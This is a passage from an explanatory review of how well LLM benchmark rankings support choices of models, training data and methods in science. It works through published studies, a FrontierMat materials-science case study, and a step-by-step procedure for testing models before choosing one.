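For the benchmarks on reasoning, comprehension and refusal, Desai and colleagues estimated how much the correlation between two rankings rises when the tests share a concept or a scoring format. A shared format added 0.275 and a shared concept added 0.138. When they distinguished only between tests marked by a judge model and all others, a shared format added 0.526 and a shared concept added nothing. The estimates therefore depend a lot on how one defines a format. Existing benchmarks also don't pair every concept with every format, which makes the two effects hard to separate. None of the concepts was a scientific field, but the result is a good reason to be suspicious of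 a chemistry ranking based on a single format.

### Could one general ability explain the correlations?

Some models may be better at everything. Tests of reasoning and of knowledge would then produce similar rankings even if each measured exactly what it should. Desai and colleagues concede that their analysis doesn't account for this possibility.

A lot of evidence points to a strong common factor across benchmarks. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analysed 96 model configurations, each with scores on the same 12 benchmarks from the Artificial Analysis website. The average rho between benchmarks was 0.79, and one component accounted for 79% of the variation in scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one component accounted for 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks, but its data come from the same website,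 so this is hardly independent confirmation. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.82 among eight older benchmarks, though the correlations for some pairs were based on as few as five models.

However, a common factor may not be an ability. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) found that the dominant factor in a large set of open-model results looked like a stand-in for model size. In Zhu's data, release date accounted for about half of the variation in the leading factor.

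Like tau, the strength of the factor depends on which models are in the table. Let *G* be the variance between models in general ability and *S* the variance in the specific ability each test is meant to measure. Ignoring noise, two tests of unrelated specific abilities will correlate at

*G* / (*G* + *S*)

In a table that includes tiny and outdated models, *G* might be nine times *S*, which gives a correlation of 0.9. Among models whose general ability varies a third as widely, *G* equals *S* and the correlation is 0.5. A laboratory choosing between a few leading models is closer to the second case, so a specific strength in chemistry could matter a great deal to its choice while barely showing in the full table.

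Zhu looked for such specific strengths by predicting each model's score on one benchmark from its scores on the other eleven. By the usual statistical criteria there was only one factor, but three factors predicted scores better than one did, both on the four benchmarks of paid professional work and on the other eight. On the professional benchmarks, the squared error fell by 0.037, on a scale where always guessing the average gives an error of about 1. The gain is small and reversed when Zhu used decision-tree methods, so this is modest evidence that the benchmarks measure more than one thing.

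Saying that the tests measure general ability is a reasonable defence of them, but it does little to justify naming them after specific scientific abilities. If a ranking for chemical reasoning actually ranks models by general ability, a chemist could have used almost any broad benchmark instead.

### Giving every model the same practice

Models also differ in how much their training has prepared them for a type of question. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, distinguish this from training on leaked test questions. A developer who includes many exam-style questions in the training data hasn't cheated, but the model may outscore an equally capable one trained on fewer.

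In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) tried to give models equal practice on each benchmark. They used 61 open models with up to 14 billion parameters and 24 benchmarks that come with training questions. Before each test, they trained every model on that benchmark's training questions for five passes, tried three learning rates, and kept the version that did best on separate validation questions. Average agreement between the benchmarks' model rankings (Kendall's tau) rose from 0.52 to 0.76, and agreement rose for 274 of the 276 benchmark pairs.

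Their science category has only two benchmarks, SciQ (science exam questions) and PIQA (everyday physical common sense):

| Rankings compared | Tau before practice | Tau after practice |
|---|---|---|
| SciQ and PIQA | 0.66 | 0.77 |
| Science and medicine | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| Science and question answering | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| Science and mathematics | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| Science and language understanding | 0.33 | 0.71 |

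After practice, the two science rankings agreed more closely with each other, which strengthened the convergent evidence. But both agreed even more closely with the ranking for general question answering, so the discriminant evidence did not improve. One component explained 86% of the variation between models. The method therefore seems good at ranking models by overall potential but poor at identifying which one is particularly suited to science.

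A model may lead a chemistry ranking because its training included more chemistry. Someone comparing training methods might treat that advantage as practice and want to remove it, but a chemist would consider it knowledge of the subject.

Zhang and colleagues also found that how well the untuned base models predicted ordinary text was a good guide to their scores after practice. This suggests that practice reveals existing differences between the models. However, the team excluded six benchmarks where training had odd effects, such as failing to help more than a fifth of the models, so the gains on an arbitrary benchmark may be smaller.

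There is also a theoretical argument for the method. *Leaderboard Incentives* (2026) treats benchmarking as a game between developers who tune their models for the test. Ordinary benchmarks have no stable outcome in this game. If evaluators tune every model before testing, the game has, under mild conditions, a single stable outcome that ranks the models by underlying quality.

Choosing the practice material is difficult. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) trained one model separately on 1,000 examples from each of several sources, and its accuracy on 500 mathematics problems varied by more than 16 points depending on the source. They propose that the model practise first on a single solved example, then on the benchmark's own questions. The second stage doesn't use the correct answers and instead rewards whichever answer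 the model gives most often.

With this method, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model nearly caught up with versions of itself that had extra training for reasoning and had led by an average of 27 points in published results. One version, trained on the outputs of a stronger model, kept its lead. Wang and Heckel conclude that much of the published lead came from familiarity with the task. But the practice may have taught the base model skills the other versions had already learned, which would also close the gap.

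A more basic objection is that practice changes the model, and most users will never deploy the changed version. Suppose model A scores 72% as released and 76% after practice, while model B scores 65% and 80%. Model A is better for a chemist who uses a chatbot as released, and model B is better for a company that will train the model on its own data. Zhang and colleagues accept this and recommend testing models directly when they are ready to deploy. Their method also requires training each model, which rules out many commercial models.

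### Agreement with tests that experts wrote

For a narrow field, evaluators can check a benchmark's convergent validity by comparing it with a test that experts built. *SciCustom* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) did this for a system that assembles benchmarks on request. The system labels a large collection of questions with 641 scientific concepts. Several models then vote on which concepts a requested topic needs, and the system selects matching questions and has a model add wrong options.

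The team ranked ten models with the resulting tests and compared the orders with those from expert-written questions. These are the rhos for the six chemistry topics, where the expert questions came from ChemBench:

| Topic | SciCustom | GPQA-Diamond | Questions written by GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organic | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.38 |
| Analytical | 0.86 | 0.61 | −0.11 |
| Technical | 0.86 | 0.03 | −0.07 |
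| Physical | 0.74 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| Inorganic | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.05 |
| Materials science | 0.42 | 0.21 | −0.04 |

For five healthcare topics, SciCustom's rho ranged from 0.42 in medical genetics to 0.78 in nutrition. It ranked the same model first as the experts' questions did in eight of the 11 topics. GPQA-Diamond agreed best with the experts' questions in organic chemistry, as one would expect from GPQA's mix of questions.

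Shared format can't explain all of this agreement, since GPT-5's questions were also multiple-choice and their rankings agreed poorly. But with only ten models, a rho below about 0.65 could easily be chance, and only six of SciCustom's 11 are above that. When three master's students checked 50 of the converted chemistry questions, they rated 92% correct but only 70% relevant to the topic. Gu and colleagues take these figures as confirmation of quality, which seems generous given how many questions were off topic.

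Because the figure for materials science was low, Gu and colleagues compared ChemBench with MatSci-NLP, a second expert-built benchmark in the field. The rank correlation between the two was only 0.31. They suggest that the field is so broad that the benchmarks test different parts of it. This is plausible, but with ten models the 95% interval for a rho of 0.31 runs from about −0.4 to 0.8. The question format may also contribute, since MatSci-NLP consists of classification questions. For now, neither benchmark alone is enough to conclude that a model is best at materials science.

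### Is a test better if it separates models more?

Runcie and colleagues criticise ChemBench because it hardly distinguishes models that reason before answering from models that don't. GPT-4o, which doesn't, scored 61%, and o1, which does, scored 64%. About 93% of the questions are multiple-choice, and a model can often solve those by eliminating options.

The ChemIQ benchmark has 816 short-answer questions about molecules, with tasks such as counting carbon atoms, naming a structure or predicting the product of a reaction. Models without reasoning scored 3% to 7%, and three reasoning models from 2025 scored 50% to 57%.

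This is good evidence that ChemIQ measures something that reasoning improves. It is weaker evidence against ChemBench, because models with similar abilities should get similar scores on a valid test. In the version that Runcie and colleagues describe, nearly two-thirds of ChemBench's questions concern toxicity and safety or chemists' preferences between compounds, and long reasoning may not help much with those. The criticism does hold if the ChemBench score is presented as a measure of chemical reasoning.

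Some of ChemIQ's gap also depends on answer extraction. A more flexible rule for finding DeepSeek R1's answers raised its score from 24% to 50%.

Short answers don't prevent shortcuts either. In one type of question, the model must count the bonds between two marked atoms in a molecule written as a SMILES string. In the standard form, one marked atom always comes first, so a model can often infer the count from the position of the other. When the team rewrote the same molecules with their atoms in random order, the performance of OpenAI's o3-mini fell by about 40%, so part of its original score came from the order of the atoms in the string rather than from understanding the molecule.

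### From questions to research projects

In *Evaluating Large Language Models in Scientific Discovery*, Song, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested more directly than most whether benchmark scores predict performance in research. Experts in biology, chemistry, materials science and physics divided research projects into 43 scenarios, such as predicting a reaction or interpreting a spectrum, and wrote or collected 1,125 questions about them. The team then had models work on eight whole projects, in which a model proposed candidates, software evaluated them, and the model used the results to propose better ones.

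The best score on the questions was 60% in chemistry and physics, 71% in biology and 75% in materials science, while GPT-5 scored 86% on GPQA-Diamond. Song and colleagues see a gap between exam questions and research. The lower scores suggest that a GPQA score overstates how many research questions a model can answer, but they don't show that GPQA ranks models wrongly. Some of the reaction questions also came from GPQA.

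Variation within a subject is a bigger problem for rankings. GPT-5 scored 85% on retrosynthesis but 23% on working out structures from NMR data, and both count as chemistry. Even the NMR task is broad. On ChemIQ, Gemini 2.5 Pro identified up to 94% of very small molecules from simulated NMR data, but only 10 of 50 when the set included larger ones.

Question scores only partly predicted project results. No model did well on questions about transition-metal complexes (molecules built around a metal atom), yet three found the best complex among 1.37 million candidates within 100 suggestions. Song and colleagues take this to mean that detailed knowledge matters less than a sense of which direction to search. The question scores are unreliable, though, because the scenario on the properties of these complexes has only ten questions.

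In retrosynthesis, by contrast, the top models did well on the questions but failed to beat conventional software at planning complete routes. GPT-4o was the best language model on the route-planning project, although the *Supplementary Information for "Evaluating LLMs in Scientific Discovery"* ranks it tenth of 11 by average question score, with 49% against 66% for GPT-5.

No model led on all eight projects. The team used one search strategy and one way of prompting, so another setup might have produced different winners, but the retrosynthesis result has a fairly clear cause. Many of the questions were multiple choice and only required models to pick a sensible bond to break. The project required them to write out every molecule along a route, and GPT-5 produced more invalid SMILES strings there than GPT-4o did.

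## Using a ranking to choose a model, training data or a method

Suppose model A scores 54% on a materials benchmark and model B scores 51%, and a laboratory decides to use A. That decision rests on five premises:

1. The gap is not an accident of which questions the evaluators drew.
2. The marking did not create the gap.
3. The gap survives reasonable changes of prompt, settings and interface.
4. The benchmark measures the ability the laboratory needs.
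5. The order carries over to the setting and scale in which the laboratory will work.

If one premise fails, the gap is no longer a good reason to prefer A, though A may still be the better model. The argument can be weak even when each of its five premises is likely to hold. If each had a 90% chance of holding, independently of the others, the chance that all five hold would be only 59%.

A leaderboard ranks finished models, so using it to choose a method also requires assuming that the method caused the model's rank. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a new architecture. Newer models need less computing to reach a given benchmark score. Better architectures could be the reason, but training data has also become more similar to benchmark tasks over the same years, so a developer may credit the architecture for gains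 that came from the data. To attribute a gain to a method, a developer needs to compare two models that differ only in that method.

### What a wrong choice costs

Even if all five premises hold, A may not be worth its price. A simple way to compare two models is

cost per question = price + (1 − accuracy) × loss from a wrong answer

Suppose model A is right 90% of the time and costs 6 cents per question, while model B is right 88% of the time and costs 1 cent. A is worth the extra 5 cents only if a wrong answer costs more than $2.50. If a wrong answer costs 50 cents, B is the better choice, even if A's true lead is four points. In that case the laboratory can stop testing, since no plausible result would change its decision.

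Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, use a fuller version that also puts a price on delay and refusals to answer. On difficult mathematics problems, reasoning models were better value once a mistake cost more than one cent. They conclude that people automating meaningful work should usually use the most powerful model available. That is sensible when the gap in accuracy is large, but price or speed can easily matter more when two models are close in accuracy.

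A safety-critical choice needs more evidence, partly because even a small difference between models matters when a mistake could cause a large loss. Average accuracy also counts every mistake equally. Suppose model A makes fewer mistakes than model B overall, but 1% of A's answers are dangerous, compared with 0.1% of B's. B is safer for work on a part that could fail in flight. To show with 95% confidence that a model gives dangerous answers less than 0.1% of the time, evaluators need it to answer about 3,000 representative questions without giving a dangerous answer. The laboratory may also find that neither model is good enough to use without a person checking its work.

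### Choosing training data with small models

This problem is harder when developers choose a corpus, the text on which a model first trains. They can't afford to train a large model on every candidate, so they train small ones and assume that the corpora will rank in the same order for large models. Decision accuracy measures how often that assumption is correct.

*DataDecide* (Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether small models can predict which training corpus is better for a larger model. It used 1,050 models, one for each combination of 25 corpora, 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and three random seeds. For each of the 300 pairs of corpora, the true winner was the corpus whose 1-billion-parameter models had the higher average score over the three seeds. The scores came from ten multiple-choice benchmarks, including MMLU and two sets of school science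 questions.

Models with 150 million parameters picked the better corpus in about 80% of the 300 pairs (a Kendall's tau of 0.6), using roughly 2% of the computing. That is useful but far from safe, since about 60 of the choices would be wrong. The 80% is an average over all pairs, so it doesn't mean that the top-ranked corpus has an 80% chance of being the best of the 25.

Some benchmarks gave much better predictions than others. ARC Easy, one of the school science sets, gave consistent predictions with a hundred-thousandth of the computing used to train the target model. Predictions from BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, were hardly better than guessing unless they came from partly trained models of the full target size. Developers often fit a curve to results from several small sizes and extrapolate it, but this led to no better decisions than testing at one size with the same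 computing. In principle it should help, because the curves can show one corpus overtaking another as models grow, which a test at one size cannot.

These results are for models of up to 1 billion parameters, trained on 100 tokens per parameter. König and colleagues point out that small models alone can't show that a ranking will hold at a larger scale. Checking this requires at least a few larger experiments.

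Training settings can also reverse the order in which corpora rank. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on two versions of the same corpus, one with stricter removal of duplicates. The version with less strict removal did better at one learning rate (the size of each training step), but the stricter version did better at a slightly higher rate. Developers later tune the settings to the corpus they choose, so the small test should predict which corpus does best after tuning, not which does best under the same settings for every corpus. Training the small models with a very low learning rate predicted this much better. Across 23 corpora, Spearman's rho between the small models' ranking and the ranking from tuned models of 1 billion parameters rose above 0.95.

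### Signal and noise

Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, asked why some benchmarks guide these decisions better than others. They used 30 benchmarks and 465 models, of which 120 are saved versions of just four models. (The paper's abstract gives 375, but its itemised list supports the higher figure.) They define

signal = (highest score − lowest score) / average score

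noise = standard deviation of one model's last few scores during training / their average

The signal comes from the spread of scores across a group of models trained with similar amounts of computing. The noise comes from saved versions of a model near the end of its training, when its score still varies although its ability barely changes. Suppose the models score between 40% and 50%, with an average of 45%, and each model's score varies by one point around its own level. Dividing the 10-point spread and the one-point variation by the average gives a signal of 0.22 and a noise of 0.022, so their ratio is 10.

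The ratio of the two quantities accounted for 63% of the variation in decision accuracy between benchmarks, while neither quantity predicted it well by itself. The team tried more than 20 measures of spread and kept the one that predicted best, so the 63% is a little inflated, but the next best measure did almost as well.

A large benchmark can still be noisy. A language model wrote one test with over 30,000 questions, and the full test was noisier than a random 300 questions from ARC Easy. This noise is separate from sampling error, which more questions reduce, so a developer needs to check both.

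The team tried three ways to improve the ratio. One was to keep only the subjects with the best ratios. Using 16 of MMLU's 57 subjects raised decision accuracy by 2.6 points, and using six subjects of the machine-written test raised it by 5 points. These gains may be somewhat overstated, because the team seems to have picked those numbers of subjects after seeing the results. Choosing subjects this way also changes what the test covers, so a steadier MMLU doesn't help a chemist if the chemistry questions have been dropped.

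Heineman and colleagues suggest that a low ratio may also reveal faulty questions. Of the 20 MMLU subjects with errors in at least 5% of their questions, ten were among the 20 with the lowest ratios. But chance alone would put about seven there, so this is weak evidence.

Another way was to average each model's last few saved versions. This raised decision accuracy for the average of all 30 benchmarks from 68.9% to 71.3%, or by about seven pairs in 300. Accuracy on single benchmarks changed little. The paper's text reports improvement on all but two, but its table shows small losses on five when the team averaged both the small and the large models.

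The largest gains came from replacing accuracy with bits per byte, which measures how unlikely the model finds the text of the correct answer. It gives a smooth score even when a small model can't solve anything. These are the decision accuracies for predicting the order at 1 billion parameters from 150 million:

| Benchmark | Usual score (%) | Bits per byte (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ARC Challenge (harder school science) | 83.3 | 95.0 |
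| MMLU-Pro | 83.0 | 89.0 |
| MMLU | 89.0 | 92.0 |
| GSM8K | 46.0 | 76.7 |
| Competition mathematics | 51.0 | 90.0 |
| PIQA | 73.3 | 72.7 |

The 90% figure for mathematics seems to mean that small models' bits per byte predicts large models' bits per byte, since the paper's definition ranks both with the same metric. A developer, though, wants to know which model will solve more problems. Magnusson and colleagues tested whether a similar measure predicts this. Using it raised decision accuracy to about 80% on programming problems but left it near chance on mathematics.

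A related method can help choose between finished models when the real test is too expensive to run. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, gave each model an expert's worked solution and measured how well the model predicted each next token. They combined 80 such measures into one score, tuned it on four benchmarks and used it to rank 18 models on two others. The average rho with the true ranking was 0.81, compared with 0.36 for a ranking based on how well the models predicted ordinary web text. However, the models ranged from 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, so many pairs were probably easy to order. The method also needs the model's full token probabilities, which companies rarely provide.

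### How saturation removes the signal

A benchmark *saturates* when the best models score so close to its practical ceiling that it can no longer separate them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) measures this on 60 benchmarks with an index, whose formula *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) restates:

index = exp(−*R*²)

Here *R* is the gap among the top five models divided by its standard error. A gap of one standard error gives a saturation score of 0.37, which is moderate. A gap of a third of a standard error gives 0.89, just short of the highest category. Older and more widely cited benchmarks had higher scores, and benchmarks with open-ended questions were no less saturated than those with closed ones.

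The figures from Heineman and colleagues show what happens to the two parts of their ratio as models grow:

| Benchmark | Signal, 1.5B models | Noise, 1.5B | Signal, 32B models | Noise, 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (finishing a description) | 0.180 | 0.005 | 0.028 | 0.003 |
| SocialIQA (everyday social situations) | 0.119 | 0.014 | 0.026 | 0.013 |
| MATH 500 (competition problems) | 0.491 | 0.539 | 0.383 | 0.089 |

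On SocialIQA, the signal fell by almost 80% from small to larger models while the noise hardly changed, so the signal-to-noise ratio dropped from 8.7 to 2.0. MATH 500 was too hard for the small models, whose scores were mostly noise, but became useful for larger ones. A benchmark therefore works over a limited range of ability, and a developer comparing small models may need a different one from a chemist comparing the newest models. At both sizes, the signal was measured on open models from different developers, so it partly reflects which models were available.

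### Testing the premises on FrontierMat

*FrontierMat* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026), published in October, presents a benchmark of 330 multiple-choice problems for people who develop new materials. Each problem is based on a real study. It describes an experiment and asks for either a withheld result or the conclusions that the evidence supports. Some problems come from unpublished work at 13 research groups, and experts in each field reviewed every problem. More than one option is correct in 232 of the problems.

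| Model | Score (%) |
|---|---|
| FrontierMat-Model (the team's own) | 55.4 |
| GPT-6-Astra | 53.7 |
| GPT-6-Sol | 51.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 47.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 47.3 |
| GLM-5.3 | 45.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 36.7 |

To test whether the order was due to chance in which problems were sampled, the team drew 330 problems with replacement 10,000 times and ranked the five general-purpose models from GPT-6-Astra to GLM-5.3 each time. GPT-6-Astra came first in 97% of these resamples, but its lead over GPT-6-Sol was not statistically significant in a paired test.

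Both results can be true because they are based on different standards. If GPT-6-Astra fails to come first in 3% of resamples, that 3% lies in one tail of the distribution. The significance test counts equally large gaps in either direction, which doubles the figure to about 6%, just over the usual 5% limit. A 2.3-point lead that holds in 97% of resamples has a standard error of about 1.2 points, so its 95% interval runs from roughly −0.1 to 4.7 points and just includes zero. A benchmark like this one would need about 730 problems for a true gap of that size to be significant 80% of the time.

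For a laboratory choosing between GPT-6-Astra and GPT-6-Sol today at equal cost, GPT-6-Astra is the better choice. It is much more likely than not to be the stronger model on problems like these, though its lead is probably small. GPT-6-Sol took a median of 39 seconds per problem and GPT-6-Astra took 71, so someone who values speed could reasonably choose GPT-6-Sol.

A model's lead can depend on the marking rule. Here, a response earns full marks for exactly the right set of options, half marks if it leaves some out, and nothing if it includes a wrong one, which rewards caution. On the problems with several correct options, GPT-6-Astra left some out 30% of the time, which earned it about 10.5 of its 53.7 points. It selected every correct option plus a wrong one 19% of the time, compared with 35% to 49% for the other four general-purpose models. Under all-or-nothing marking, GPT-6-Astra would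 score about 43%, and its lead would depend on how often the others had also earned half marks. The published rule suits a laboratory that wants to avoid false leads, but one that would rather check a few extra ideas than miss a good one might prefer a different rule.

There is less evidence on whether the ranking holds under different test conditions. The main results use one prompt format and each model's highest reasoning setting, without tools. The order might change if researchers let the models search the literature.

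FrontierMat also shows how a topic score can mislead. Chen and colleagues label a problem *cross-scale* if solving it means linking levels of structure, such as predicting the strength of a part from the arrangement of its fibres. GPT-6-Astra scored 66.3% on these problems and 45.5% on the rest. Question format and source may explain some of this gap. Cross-scale problems more often had a single correct option, which makes them easier to get right, and they included every problem from the research groups.

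The mix of single-answer and multi-answer problems can hide the difficulty of crossing scales. In an invented example, models score 90% on single-answer problems and 30% on multi-answer problems when the science involves one scale, and 85% and 20% when it crosses scales. If 20% of the one-scale problems and 60% of the cross-scale problems have a single answer, models average 42% on the one-scale problems and 59% on the cross-scale problems, even though crossing scales is harder in both formats.

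When the team compared problems with the same format and the same kind of source, the five models scored an average of 8.7 points lower on cross-scale problems, with gaps ranging from 4.6 to 11.3 points. The matching doesn't remove every difference. For instance, electrical problems are mostly cross-scale and were the hardest, so the subject may explain part of the gap. Still, anyone who relied on the raw column would trust models most with cross-scale problems, which they handle worst.

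The general-purpose models all failed on the same 129 problems, and on 81 of those at least three models gave the same wrong answer. The paper attributes most errors to models choosing a plausible answer over the result observed in the study. Expert review supports this, but wrong reference answers could also explain why models agreed on an answer marked wrong, so these 81 problems are the ones to recheck first.

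Chen and colleagues warn that a high score doesn't mean a model is fit for research without supervision, where a wrong prediction could waste an expensive series of experiments or compromise a safety-critical component.

### Can a benchmark guide training and still test it?

FrontierMat-Model is the open Qwen3.5 model further trained on materials papers and about 133,000 worked questions and other tasks. Its score on FrontierMat rose from 36.7% to 55.4%. The team designed the training around the weakness that FrontierMat had revealed, so the benchmark is no longer an independent test of this model.

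The paper states that no FrontierMat problem, option or answer entered the training, but other information about the benchmark did. The team used 786 practice problems, with the same mix of subjects as FrontierMat, to decide which papers to weight more heavily, and about 3,400 training items followed the benchmark's format. The training text leaves out papers from 2026 and a random 1% of the rest, but FrontierMat's published sources go back to 1998, and the paper describes no separate step to remove those sources. The model may therefore have been trained on some of the studies whose results it had to predict. The commercial models may have been trained on them too, though probably with less emphasis on materials.

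About 16 of the 18.7 points gained come from problems with several correct options, where the score rose from 16.1% to 38.3%. FrontierMat-Model ticked every correct option plus a wrong one on only 5% of them. Knowing when to leave a plausible option blank is partly scientific judgement and partly exam technique, and the score doesn't separate the two. The original model's responses that were cut off by the length limit explain at most 7.6 points of the rise on these problems, even assuming they would all have earned full marks.

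The results on other benchmarks help, because the team didn't write those tests and ran both models with identical settings:

| Benchmark | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MSQA (materials questions from papers) | 65.2 | 73.8 |
| MatSciBench (textbook calculations) | 58.4 | 72.4 |
| MaScQA (entrance-exam questions) | 94.8 | 94.9 |
| MMLU | 84.8 | 82.5 |
| Average of six general tests, including MMLU | 79.0 | 79.8 |

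The 14-point gain on MatSciBench is the best evidence that the model improved at materials science more generally, since those answers are free-form. MaScQA is saturated, so it can't show a difference. But both tests compare the trained model only with the original Qwen3.5. The claim that it matches GPT-6-Astra rests on FrontierMat alone, and GPT-6-Astra had no such training for that benchmark. A laboratory can fairly conclude that the training helped Qwen3.5, but it has much less reason to replace GPT-6-Astra with the trained model.

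The experiments relevant to choosing a training method used a smaller model, with 0.8 billion parameters. Giving more weight to useful papers raised its FrontierMat score by 0.3 points, with an interval from −0.6 to 1.1. The full method, which trains separate modules for different scales of structure on answers from a model that has seen the evidence, added 2.5 points. Training a single module on the same answers did nearly as well, and the difference of 0.4 points could easily be chance. The single module is simpler, so it is the natural choice until a larger experiment shows a difference. These gains may not carry over to the main model, because it learned from a copy of itself, while the small model learned from the answers of a much larger one.

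### Using the same test many times

A test set becomes less reliable whenever its results influence the next model, even if the questions stay secret. Suppose a team makes 20 equally good versions of a model, and each version's score has an independent standard error of one point. The highest-scoring version will, on average, score about 1.9 points above its true level. That is slightly more than FrontierMat-Model's lead over GPT-6-Astra, although Chen and colleagues don't report choosing between versions in this way.

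*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) notes that heavily reused benchmarks tend to stay useful for longer than worst-case theory suggests. When researchers tested models on fresh versions of old test sets, scores fell, but most of the improvements seen on the old sets carried over.

Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, measured the effect of this kind of tuning. They trained 36,000 small models on five image and language tasks and chose the training settings using either a separate validation set or the test set. Tuning on the test set raised scores, usually only slightly, and the ranking barely changed if every model was tuned the same way. However, comparing a model tuned on the test set with others that weren't is unfair. They cite a model that climbed into the top ranks of a set of drug-property leaderboards after its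 makers deliberately tuned it on the test set. FrontierMat-Model is a milder case, since the benchmark guided its design but not the design of the other models.

Detailed feedback increases the risk that an entry ranks first on reused questions but not on fresh ones. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, attacked copies of four language-model benchmarks with thousands of random combinations of two models, then used the feedback to build a final entry. When the feedback covered only new record totals, this happened to the final entry in 49% of trials. When it included task-by-task scores for every entry that no earlier one had beaten on all tasks, the figure rose to 95%. These were deliberate attacks with up to 32,768 submissions, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often the problem occurs in ordinary development. The results still support keeping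 some questions sealed, because scientists want benchmarks to publish scores by topic.

### A procedure for choosing

Before looking at any scores, the person choosing should write down the options and the smallest gap that would change the decision. If the better model costs 10 cents more per question and a wrong answer costs $5, that gap is 0.10/5, or two percentage points. The rest follows from it:

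1. Describe the real work: the mix of questions, the tools, the interface and the mistakes that would do serious harm.
2. Use public rankings to make a shortlist. Include every model that the benchmark can't separate from the leader, and at least one cheap one. Ignore saturated benchmarks.
3. Collect held-out questions from the laboratory's own past work, preferably with unpublished answers. Seal some of them for later.
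4. Fix the prompts, the marking and the number of questions, then run every shortlisted model on the same ones. Read a sample of responses to check the marking.
5. Compare the interval for the gap with the smallest gap that matters.
6. Try the finalists on the real task, with someone judging the results who doesn't know which model produced them.

Suppose the laboratory runs 400 questions, and on a quarter of them one of the two best models is right and the other is wrong. The standard error of the gap is about 2.5 points. If the expensive model leads by eight points, the interval runs from about 3 to 13, which is entirely above the two-point threshold, so the extra price is worth paying. If it leads by three, the interval runs from about −2 to 8, which includes the threshold, so the laboratory can't yet tell whether the extra price is worth paying.

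More questions are worth buying only if they cost less than the mistake they might prevent. At 20,000 questions a year, wrongly choosing the cheaper model when the true gap is four points would cost the laboratory $2,000 a year. If another thousand expert-written questions would cost more than that, the laboratory should stop testing and use the cheaper model. If a wrong answer could injure someone, it should keep testing or keep a person in charge of the decision.

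The last step in choosing training data is to train larger models on the two best corpora, with the settings tuned for each. The last step in choosing a method is to train the same model with and without it, at the largest scale the developer's budget allows, and score both versions on the sealed questions.
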